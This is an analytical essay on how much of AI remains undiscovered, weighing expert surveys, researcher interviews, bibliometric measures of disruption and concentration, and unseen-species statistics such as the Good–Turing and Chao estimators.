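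The answers on reliability are more direct evidence that researchers want methods they don't yet have. AAAI listed six ways to make AI more factual, and research on new neural network architectures was the most popular, with 73 per cent of respondents calling it important or very important. External fact-checking tools, which already exist, came second with 70 per cent. New architectures also came first for trustworthiness, with 77 per cent. Around 60 per cent disagreed that either problem would soon be solved. However, "new architectures" is easy to support because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular design, and people can want research on something without expecting it to work.

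AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter chaired by Rodney Brooks, concludes that people overrate AI. Among those who answered the survey questions on this theme, 79 per cent disagreed that the perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. The question did not specify whether perception was too high or too low, but most respondents probably agreed with Brooks, since 74 per cent said that hype was driving the direction of research. But Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia, who chaired the chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags a year or two behind the technology.

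In the same theme, 61 per cent of respondents wanted the community to develop an annual rating of how mature AI is at various tasks. Later researchers could then check progress against a written record instead of relying on memory, as Hanson's experts had to.

### Named researchers and their interests

Several researchers have said publicly what they think is missing, and most of them stand to gain if others agree. In 2025 Rossi, who works at IBM, told Brodsky for *Beyond big models*, an article on IBM's website, that the field needed to combine different approaches instead of only making models bigger. She pointed out that some models could solve Olympiad problems but failed at arithmetic that schoolchildren can do. IBM has a research project on the kind of hybrid system she recommends.

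Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-chaired the panel's chapter on ethics and safety, told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which signals pass only from input to output. Such circuits, he said, must be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly, so they need vast amounts of data and still have gaps. As evidence, he noted that ordinary players can beat Go programs thought to be superhuman. He also said that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4 and that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake.

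In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (February 2025), Gary Marcus wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who founded a machine-learning company and sold it to Uber. He had argued for years that scaling would probably fail, so his reputation was at stake.

Company leaders have named gaps too. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Hassabis listed reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a plan into steps, and those steps into smaller ones). He also said that models were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others. His company sells such models, so his admission that they lack basic abilities is somewhat more credible, although it also helps to justify more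 spending on research. Sutskever was running a new company when he said in November 2025 that something important was missing, and that company had more to gain from new ideas than from trying to outspend OpenAI. In 2026 Pachocki, whose employer sells the models, expected further large jumps within a few years.

None of these people said how many breakthroughs were missing. Hassabis and Rossi listed missing abilities, but such a list does not determine how many discoveries are needed. One new method may supply several abilities, as training large networks to predict text did for translation and summarising, and a single ability may need several new methods.

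### Twenty-five interviews on automating AI research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether AI would come to do AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits.

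They found seven of the 25 through published work on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. They found eight more through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. That proportion would probably be lower among researchers in general, who are less likely to have worked on the subject.

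Seventeen interviewees expected a similar sequence, in which AI would become very good at coding, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole projects. Those at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs.

There were exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, because an AI with enough computing power could search through the many choices in building a model. A PhD student thought current language models could not produce paradigm-changing ideas. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

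The interviewees offered several explanations for the split between company researchers and academics. Company researchers had watched models overcome one supposed limit after another, and one said colleagues' past arguments against further progress had "just turned out to be false". Academics remembered decades of failed promises, and several described a culture that rewards criticism and treats talk of an intelligence explosion as slightly disreputable. Interviewees also said that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and that the companies want to impress investors.

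Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers have access to different evidence, and the gap in access could grow. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep in-house any models that can do AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. Without a release, academics would be judging the state of AI from weaker models than company staff use.

These counts are rough. A single author devised the categories for the themes, and the team used the AI model Claude to sort interviewees' positions for its charts. The abstract says that 17 of the 25 expected the most capable systems to increasingly stay internal, but the main text puts the share at half.

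The interviewees and the AAAI survey respondents answered different questions, so their answers conflict less than they seem to. Someone can believe that scaling current methods will not produce AGI but will produce an AI good enough at research to discover the missing methods. On that view, much of AI is still undiscovered, but AI may discover it instead of people.

### Milestones they would accept

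Field and colleagues also asked interviewees what evidence would change their minds. Coding came up most often. A professor from China suggested a model that could write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. A researcher at a nonprofit would have been impressed by an AI that trained a seven-billion-parameter language model almost unaided, even if it often failed. The same researcher thought the best measure was how much AI speeds up researchers inside the leading companies, and suggested watching for a tenfold speedup.

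The PhD student who doubted that models could have paradigm-changing ideas set a demanding test. An AI would have to propose a new approach to post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, and show that the approach works on a model of about 30 billion parameters. Or it could make pretraining much more efficient, which the student expected within one or two years. Pretraining sped up in 2026, but that alone does not show that AI systems supplied the ideas.

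A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas, especially in areas they were not trained on. An interviewee at a leading AI company named two milestones, the point when nobody can explain how a model works at all and the point when the model no longer reasons in a form people can read. In 2026 Pachocki reported that reading a model's reasoning was becoming a less dependable check, which is a step towards the second milestone.

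The easiest milestone to check is METR's time horizon. An interviewee at one of the leading companies assumed that horizons would keep doubling every four months and guessed that reaching 40 hours would take another five doublings. That implies a horizon of about an hour and a quarter at the time, rising to about 15 hours in November 2026 and 40 hours in spring 2027. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks had changed, but progress was at least as fast as the interviewee had assumed.

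### Known obstacles and unknown solutions

Experts can test today's systems and say what they do badly, but they cannot list the methods that would fix the problem, just as Brewster could not explain the dark lines in the spectrum. The doubting PhD student likewise said of research that "there's no way you can predict" a paradigm-shifting idea before it happens. A list of obstacles is therefore better evidence that something remains to be discovered than of how much, because an obstacle may need a new theory or only a modest change to training.

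AAAI's survey is also hard to interpret because what counts as "current approaches" keeps changing. When the panel wrote, models trained to reason step by step were so new that its chapter on reasoning treated them as research into the weaknesses of language models. A year later they were standard. Companies also give models tools such as calculators and search engines, and a model can pass its proofs to a proof checker, a symbolic program that verifies each step. If such a system reached AGI, people who had called scaling insufficient could say that it had needed new methods, and their opponents could say that it was still a large neural network trained on a lot of data.

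Definitions of AGI also change. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes a comment in *Nature* in which four of the university's academics debate whether AGI has already arrived. In March 2025, other researchers there found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they identified real people as human. David Danks, one of the four academics, also co-wrote the paper in which Jensen and colleagues call another paradigm shift virtually inevitable, and that shift could still come even if AGI has arrived.

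### The obstacles of 2025 in late 2026

According to The Decoder's summary, the AAAI panel named long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory (a record of particular past events), causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world as obstacles. The panel's own chapters add factuality and reasoning with guaranteed correctness.

Reasoning has improved most clearly. Field and colleagues recount that an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in summer 2025. Rossi had named mathematics as an area where the weaknesses of language models were especially apparent. According to Pachocki, models had begun to push the boundaries of science by 2026. Long-term planning has also improved, judging by METR's time horizons. Russell's view that progress had become incremental turned out to be wrong.

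Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training, without losing existing knowledge. *Continual Learning*, a 2025 essay on a proposed definition of AGI, judged progress on long-term memory storage to be effectively zero. *Challenges on the Path to AGI*, an April 2026 blog post, still lists memory as the first major gap. Models can save notes and read them later, but this is different from learning a skill.

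Factual accuracy improved slowly. AAAI reported that in December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. *Challenges on the Path to AGI* reported that in April 2026 the best models still scored below 60 per cent without tools or extended reasoning. The test measures recall, so it understates how accurate a model is when it can look things up.

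The same post lists causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world as unsolved problems. It says robots trained in simulation often fail outside it and data from real robots is scarce. The evidence on causal reasoning is mixed, since a model that carries out research projects has to work out why an experiment failed. The AAAI panel's chapter on embodied AI is more optimistic about robots than the survey's headline result. It says researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for an intelligent robot, and there seem to be no intrinsic obstacles to one that performs at human level.

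Alignment has also remained difficult. In 2025 the panel's chapter on ethics and safety called current alignment methods "extremely brittle" and questioned whether any of them was the right approach. In 2026, when models were far more capable, Pachocki also used the word "brittle" to describe how well-trained behaviour holds up outside the average case.

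## What the record of published papers shows

Anyone can count published papers, whereas opinions about how far AI has come depend on memory and on who answers the survey. Bibliometrics, the measurement of research through publications, citations and the words used in papers, offers four signs of a field's age. Rapid growth in the number of papers and the arrival of many new terms suggest a young field. Research in an older field tends to concentrate on a few subjects, and its papers tend to extend earlier work rather than replace it.

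### More papers and new terms

AI looks very young if we count its papers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos collected AI papers for *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) from arXiv, a server where researchers post work without waiting for peer review. Of the AI papers on arXiv in August 2020, 94 per cent had appeared after 2012 and 60 per cent after 2018. In the first half of 2020, AI papers made up a fifth of everything posted on the server, which also covers physics and mathematics.

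Later totals for all subjects show why paper counts are a poor measure of discovery. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools that make some aspects of research faster and easier. Because research careers depend on publishing, researchers write more papers when papers become easier to write.

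On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) explains that the limit does not apply to co-authors, so large groups can take turns submitting. Submissions still reached about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If a stricter limit reduces the total, that will not mean there is less to discover.

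New terms are a more specific sign. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted papers on "large language models" at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and found 5 in 2022 and 447 in 2025. In 2024 the term overtook "reinforcement learning" (training by trial and reward) as the most common topic across all the conferences in the study.

Shrinking topics are harder to interpret. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) examined more than 100,000 AI conference papers from 2020 to 2025. It treats flat or falling paper counts in subjects such as neural machine translation as a sign that they are maturing. But general language models now translate too, so researchers may have moved the same work under another heading.

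The results also depend on which publications a study covers. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorted AI research into 150 topics and found that journals leaned towards fuzzy logic and expert systems, while conferences leaned towards robotics and deep learning. A study that covers only conferences will therefore make AI look like a younger field than one that covers only journals.

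### Measuring disruptiveness

A disruptive paper, in the bibliometric sense, is one that later authors cite without citing the work it built on. The usual measure is the CD index, short for consolidation and disruption:

$$CD_t = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_B$ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and $N_R$ is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper. The counts cover papers published within $t$ years, usually five. A score of 1 means that all the counted papers cite the paper but none of its references, and a score of −1 means that they all cite the paper and at least one of its references.

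Suppose that six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only its references. The score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The same paper can score very differently for reasons that have little to do with its quality:

| Case | Cite only the paper | Cite both | Cite only its references | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known sources | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Famous sources | 6 | 2 | 92 | 0.04 |
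| Reference list missing from the database | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) shows that the index mainly measures whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computability displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel. Even papers that won Nobel Prizes average only about 0.1, and 70 per cent of some 41 million journal articles score zero or less. A paper that showed how to train transformers for a tenth of the cost would probably get a low score, because most people who used the method would also cite the original transformer paper.

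### The dispute over declining disruptiveness

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that, across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, average disruptiveness had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century. According to *The Economist*, the finding was cited in Congressional hearings and in speeches by White House officials as evidence that science was slowing down.

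Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a software bug had omitted from the charts 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1, but the averages still included them. In a similar open database, 97 per cent of the papers with that score had no recorded references, like the paper in the last row of the table. They checked a random sample of these papers against the original documents and found that 93 per cent did have references. Such errors are more common for older papers, so the average score falls over time as record-keeping improves. When Holst and colleagues removed the papers scoring 1, the decline almost disappeared.

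Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered that the critics' own database included millions of editorials and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, none of which are research or would be expected to have references. They then applied the critics' statistical model to their original data. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

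*Nature* published both sides of the dispute on 12 August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to say that data errors "can partially drive" the decline in disruptiveness, according to VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work. One of them, Vincent Ginis, said that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, quoted Funk as saying that the open question was why disruptiveness was declining.

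How people cite may be part of the answer. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) are among the critics who doubt that the index suits real citation data. According to The Economist, they argue that the average score should fall simply because there is more to cite as more work appears. After reanalysing the data, they thought disruptiveness might even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the average reference list in computer science grew from 682 words to 1,261 between 2015 and 2025. A longer list makes it more likely that later papers will cite something on it, which pushes the paper's score towards zero or below.

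In AI, disruptiveness may be rising instead. Park and colleagues mention several studies in which it rose in young or fast-changing fields, including AI, as they would expect. This is some evidence that AI is young, but citation practices can also produce a high score. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes work by Jens Newig and others on the social sciences, where high scores often came from relabelled ideas and missing citations. The index also cannot yet cover the years since ChatGPT, because with a five-year window, a paper from late 2022 has no complete score until late 2027.

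### Earlier evidence of narrowing

Researchers can more quickly measure how concentrated a field's attention is. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans found that in very large fields, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and new papers rarely become famous themselves. They suggested that readers with too much to read fall back on work that everyone knows. If so, a field with as many papers as AI can look old merely because of its size.

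Klinger and colleagues studied whether AI research was narrowing. They used software to sort the words in abstracts into several hundred topics, and measured diversity in three ways. The first measure depended on how evenly papers were spread over the topics, the second on how different the topics were, and the third on both. The choice of measure matters because under the second, a topic with a handful of papers can add as much diversity as one with thousands.

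By the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. So the deep-learning boom made AI research broader for its first five years, probably because researchers applied the new methods to vision, language, medicine and security. By the second measure, diversity rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off.

Research involving companies was less diverse than other research on all three measures. The difference was less certain when Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published. Only three of twelve estimates based on the first and third measures were clearly different from zero. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT and Stanford, although those rankings were very uncertain.

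Bekkerman and colleagues compared pairs of papers published in the same year, from 2015 to 2025, and scored each pair from 0 (identical use of words) to 1 (no words in common). The average score for computer science papers fell at an almost constant rate as their wording became more similar, though the fall slowed slightly after 2021. The average hardly changed in physics and mathematics. They attribute the fall to computer scientists concentrating on subjects such as deep learning and generative AI.

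Much of the convergence that also appeared in biomedical papers came from shared standard wording about licences and authors' contributions, and disappeared when the team removed 105 such phrases.

### Seven million computer science papers

The largest of these studies, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, October 2026), analysed 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. James Evans, who had studied large fields with Chu, was a co-author.

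To measure attention, they picked the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, meaning words that were prominent there but uncommon elsewhere. They counted how many papers each word was distinctive for, and calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists also use for incomes. If the counts in increasing order are $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it is

$$G = \frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

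This measure of concentration equals 0 when every word gets the same attention and approaches 1 when a single word gets nearly all of it. In computer science it stayed near 0.26 for decades, including the years after AlexNet, then began rising in 2017 and reached 0.33 by 2025.

Four words that share 100 uses can illustrate the size of that change. A split of 10, 19, 30 and 41 gives a coefficient of 0.26, and a split of 7, 16, 31 and 46 gives 0.33. Attention has become noticeably more unequal, but no single word comes close to taking all of it. The exact values depend on how many words one takes from each abstract, but the upturn after 2017 appears with five, ten or fifteen.

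AI's share of computer science papers also rose over those eight years, from 40 per cent to more than 55 per cent. That could account for much of the concentration, because the coefficient covers the whole of computer science. A discipline can narrow as it turns towards AI while AI itself stays as varied as before. The three studies therefore do not measure quite the same thing, which may be why they disagree about when the narrowing began:

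| Study | Subject | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | AI | To August 2020 | Diversity rose after 2012, then stalled from 2017 |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Computer science | 2015–2025 | Papers grew steadily more alike, slightly more slowly after 2021 |
| Lu and colleagues | Computer science | 1990–2025 | No change until 2017, then growing concentration |

Lu and colleagues also followed individual authors. They divided computer science into AI, systems and theory, labelled each author each year by the area in which that person published most, and counted a change of label as a move. Of 918,862 moves, 53.81 per cent ended in AI. At most, the other 46.19 per cent were departures from AI, so arrivals exceeded departures by at least 70,000. AI gained more authors than it lost in every year of the data, including the years before the transformer.

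The labels are imprecise, however. Someone who publishes one paper a year can count as changing fields with each paper, and the AI category includes work on QR codes and on recognising banknotes. The paper describes the people who move as mid-career and puts the highest probability of moving at "age 31.8". Its methods section defines age as years since first publication, which would put the peak in most people's fifties.

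Peer review also shows signs of strain. In 73,089 reviews written between 2017 and 2025, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Lu and colleagues think this is because large numbers of newcomers have become reviewers and many papers now use AI methods outside the reviewers' expertise. Most of the conferences in the sample appear only from 2023 onwards, so the changing mix of conferences may explain part of the fall.

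### Counting nouns as ideas

Concentrated attention would matter less if new ideas kept arriving at the same rate. To check whether they did, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as a stable idea in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten the next. It is new in the first year it meets this test and dead once it has failed the test three years in a row, though it can become active again later. The number of active ideas in any year is the number of nouns that have met the test so far, minus those currently dead.

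The share of new nouns rose after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017, then fell each time. AI gained more from the second wave than from the first, while in the rest of computer science the share dropped below its level before 2012. By this measure, AI appears to be at an earlier stage of development than the fields around it.

Nouns are only a rough guide to ideas. People used the words "attention" and "transformer" long before 2017, so the most influential idea in recent AI may not have registered as new, whereas a product name such as "ChatGPT" would. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they counted phrases instead of single nouns. Counting phrases helps detect new combinations of old words, but not old phrases that have acquired new meanings.

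Writing habits are also changing. Bekkerman and colleagues found 796 words that became significantly more common after 2022 and 199 that became less common, with the largest changes in computer science. The rising words are typical of text written by language models. They are about twice as frequent in abstracts, which Lu and colleagues used, as in the body of a paper. But they make up a tiny part of the vocabulary, so they probably did not produce the main pattern.

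### Fitting a ceiling to each wave

Lu and colleagues borrowed the idea of carrying capacity from ecology, where it means the largest population that an environment can support. They fitted an S-curve to the number of active ideas:

$$L(t) = n_0 + \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $n_0$ is the number of ideas inherited from the previous wave, $K$ is the number that the new wave can add, $r$ is the growth rate and $t_0$ is the year when growth starts to slow. The ceiling is therefore $n_0 + K$. The actual numbers eventually dropped below this curve, so the researchers multiplied it by $e^{-r_d(t-t_d)}$ after year $t_d$, where $r_d$ is the rate of decline.

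The researchers fitted the curve separately to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. Each period had a higher ceiling than the one before. The number of active ideas fell modestly below its ceiling after AlexNet and far below it after the transformer. They conclude that stronger breakthroughs exhaust their ideas faster.

The fitted ceilings are weak evidence for this. The formula has six adjustable numbers, and the period from 2012 to 2017 contains at most six yearly counts. A curve that flexible can pass close to almost any six points, whether or not a ceiling exists. S-curves fitted to early data are unreliable even with far more points. The drop in the counts after the transformer is better evidence because it does not depend on the formula. The drop is also more surprising than it looks, since a noun needs only ten papers to count and the number of papers kept growing.

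None of the three periods starts with the spread of large language models in 2022. The number of active ideas began to bend downwards after then, but Lu and colleagues call the period "too thin for a definitive claim" and want more years of data. Their definition also shortens the period, because a noun counts in one year only if papers use it again in the next, so papers up to 2025 give the number of active ideas only up to 2024.

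### Running out of ideas or running out of variety

One explanation for these declines is that ideas are running out. Economists who study falling research productivity call this "fishing out," meaning that researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each later one takes more effort. On this view, the difficulty depends on what is left to find, not on how researchers divide their attention.

Lu and colleagues think it does make a difference. They expect the next breakthrough to combine ideas that the present one does not use, as AlphaGo combined neural networks with an older kind of search. When nearly everyone works on the winning approach, fewer people keep those other ideas in use. They compare this with Tasmania, where people lost bone tools and fishing over thousands of years after rising seas cut them off from the Australian mainland. The usual explanation is that too few people remained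 to pass on every skill. AI has more researchers than ever, but the field may still lose variety if most of them work on the same thing.

If ideas are running out, a fall in new ones means that less of AI remains undiscovered, or at least less that is easy to find. But if the fall reflects a loss of variety in research, a great deal may remain that researchers are badly placed to find.

The record of published papers cannot settle which reading is right, because both predict that new ideas will become scarcer after a breakthrough. It does show that such a decline need not be permanent. The share of new nouns was falling before 2017, and then the transformer brought another wave. Lu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in structural biology, first with cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging molecules, and then with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.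 AlphaFold produced rather few new nouns, but it revived many that had nearly disappeared, so some ideas that had looked exhausted became useful again once researchers had a better tool.

That still does not show that concentration caused the declines. A rising Gini coefficient means that less-studied subjects have a smaller share of attention, but a subject whose share halves while the field doubles has as many papers as before. That subject may still supply what is needed for the next breakthrough. Nouns that have dropped out of use almost entirely are therefore more worrying.

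Concentration may also help a field solve puzzles efficiently, as in Kuhn's normal science. AI's abilities grew enormously in the same years that attention narrowed. Lu and colleagues reply that they are concerned with what a paradigm leaves for its successor, and that a field can pursue its paradigm and still keep some variety. They are almost certain that the early ideas behind the next wave already exist somewhere in the field, but admit that neither citations nor peer reviews reliably identify them.

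Lu and colleagues also worry that conferences are making the narrowing worse. Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted ten times as many papers as the others. Strengthening the rule brought the accepted papers closer to the tastes of those five. But the simulation measured a paper's quality by how close it was to its author's expertise, and it penalised distance from a reviewer's taste 7.5 times as heavily as distance from that expertise. This weighting made such a result likely from the start, and they present it as an illustration of what could happen, not a prediction.

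### Work that companies do not publish

All these studies miss unpublished research. Klinger and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies might withhold some results, which they expected to be mostly applied. At the time, companies made up about a tenth of the organisations taking part in AI papers on arXiv, ten times their share in other subjects. Google researchers, for example, had published the transformer in 2017.

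Secrecy is a bigger problem for these measures if it extends to basic methods. Many of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected companies to keep in-house any models that can do AI research. If companies do so and also keep secret the methods those models discover, the number of new ideas in published papers could fall while the actual rate of discovery rises.

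## Statistical methods for estimating what has not been found

Counts of papers and words cover only what researchers have already found. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have missed, and statisticians have been helping them with it since the 1940s. An unseen-species estimator is a formula that uses how often the observed kinds of thing recur to estimate how many kinds nobody has observed. If it worked for research ideas, it would give an estimate of the total number of ideas, including those not yet found.

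### Butterflies and bacteria

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet came back to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, recount that Fisher found an answer, which I. J. Good and George Toulmin later improved. Their method alternately adds and subtracts the numbers in Corbet's table:

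$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + \dots - 12 + 6 = 75$$

Corbet caught 118 species only once, which suggests that he missed many others about as rare. If he had caught every species dozens of times, a second trip would probably have turned up few new ones.

The best-known estimate of undiscovered species uses a different method, which extrapolates from broader groups of living things. Biologists still describe new species at a steady rate, but they seldom find a new phylum or class, which are among the broadest groups. Mora, Tittensor and colleagues (2011), in *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?*, estimated the final number of groups at each level from phylum down to genus, then extended the pattern to species. Their result was about 8.7 million species of animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells. Biologists had catalogued some 1.2 million, which left 86 per cent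 undescribed. The method gave roughly the right totals for 18 well-studied groups.

This method did not work for bacteria, because biologists were still finding new groups at every level of classification, so they could not estimate a final number for any level. Mora and colleagues could give only a minimum of about 10,000. *How many species are there on Earth?* (Wiens, 2023) lists later DNA-based estimates ranging from a few million kinds of bacteria to 3.2 trillion. AI looks more like bacteria than mammals in this respect, because its broadest groups are its paradigms, and researchers disagree about whether more are coming.

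### Estimating from rare sightings

Let $n$ be the number of observations and $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on the number of kinds seen exactly once, exactly twice and so on. The Good–Turing estimate, which Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The reason is that one observation, set aside at random, can stand in for the next one. It would be new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the sample, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ observations. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites a proof by Herbert Robbins that the average squared error is at most $1/n$. With 100 observations, the estimate is therefore typically within about 10 percentage points of the truth.

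Anne Chao's lower bound, from 1984, concerns the number of unseen kinds, $f_0$:

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Suppose there are $K$ kinds, all equally common, and each turns up $\lambda$ times on average. Then about $Ke^{-\lambda}$ kinds go unseen, $K\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ turn up once and $K\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}/2$ turn up twice. Putting the last two into Chao's formula gives exactly $Ke^{-\lambda}$. If some kinds are rarer than others, the true number of unseen kinds is larger than the formula's result, so that result is a minimum. For Corbet's butterflies, the minimum is 94 unseen species.

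Chao's formula also works for words. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) reports that Shakespeare's known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. The formula implies that he knew at least 23,800 more.

The Good–Toulmin forecast is the general form of the sum for Corbet. If $t$ is the number of new observations divided by the number of old ones, the expected number of new kinds is

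$$U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

This estimate is reliable up to $t=1$, where the new sample is as large as the old. Beyond that, the powers of $t$ can make the later terms enormous. For a second trip twice as long as Corbet's first, the last entry in his table, six species caught 15 times each, would alone contribute $2^{15} \times 6$, or 196,608. Statisticians can extrapolate further by giving the later terms less weight, but Orlitsky and colleagues proved that the range grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations, so squaring that number only doubles the range. No method can do fundamentally better without further assumptions.

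Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes "how much could one discover?" from "how much will we discover?", two questions that people often confuse. The Good–Toulmin forecast applies only to the second. People who say that most of AI is undiscovered usually mean the first, which is harder to answer. An idea with one chance in 10,000 of appearing in any given report has a 99 per cent chance of being absent from 100 reports, and the sample would look much the same however many even rarer ideas existed. These formulas can therefore show that many kinds remain unseen, but not that few do.

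### A worked example with invented numbers

In a made-up example, AI researchers work without contact with each other and report every idea to a registry. The registry holds 100 reports of 70 distinct ideas. Researchers reported 50 of the ideas once, 15 twice and 5 four times.

- The chance that the next report contains a new idea is about 50/100, or 50 per cent.
- The number of unseen ideas is at least $50^2/(2 \times 15)$, or about 83.
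- Another 100 reports would reveal about $50 - 15 + 0 - 5 = 30$ new ideas.

The forecast is 30 rather than 50 because the chance of a new idea falls as researchers find more of them. The 70 known ideas and at least 83 unseen ones make a total of at least 153, so the researchers have found at most 46 per cent of the ideas in this imaginary field.

A forecast for the next 900 reports needs an extra assumption. A common one is that the frequencies of rare kinds follow a power law, which means that there are always more kinds that are rarer still. If $S$ is the number of kinds seen so far, Eriksson then estimates the number of new ones as

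$$S\left[(1+t)^{\alpha} - 1\right], \qquad \alpha = \frac{f_1}{S}$$

This gives about 293 new ideas from the 900 reports. It gives 45 from the next 100, which is 50% more than the Good–Toulmin forecast. It assumes that new ideas will never run out, so using it to argue that a field is inexhaustible is circular.

### How often researchers find the same thing

To apply these formulas to a real field, researchers need to know how many people found each idea independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called such discoveries "extraordinarily frequent and typical" and noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the idea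 of multiple discovery itself.

A list of coincidences does not show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that tried to count both:

| Evidence | Share with more than one independent discoverer |
|---|---|
| 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
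| New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
| US patents, based on disputes decided in 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

Clancy inferred the first figure from a survey in which 1.2 per cent of respondents said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. He assumed that respondents were halfway through their projects. The 5.6 per cent figure is probably too high, because one author could introduce the same term in two papers.

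Important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy calculates that if an idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of rediscovery each year, more likely than not nobody will find it again within twenty years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance that nobody will find it again in that time falls to 12 per cent. This partly reconciles the low rediscovery rates with Merton's impression, because famous discoveries are the ones historians write about.

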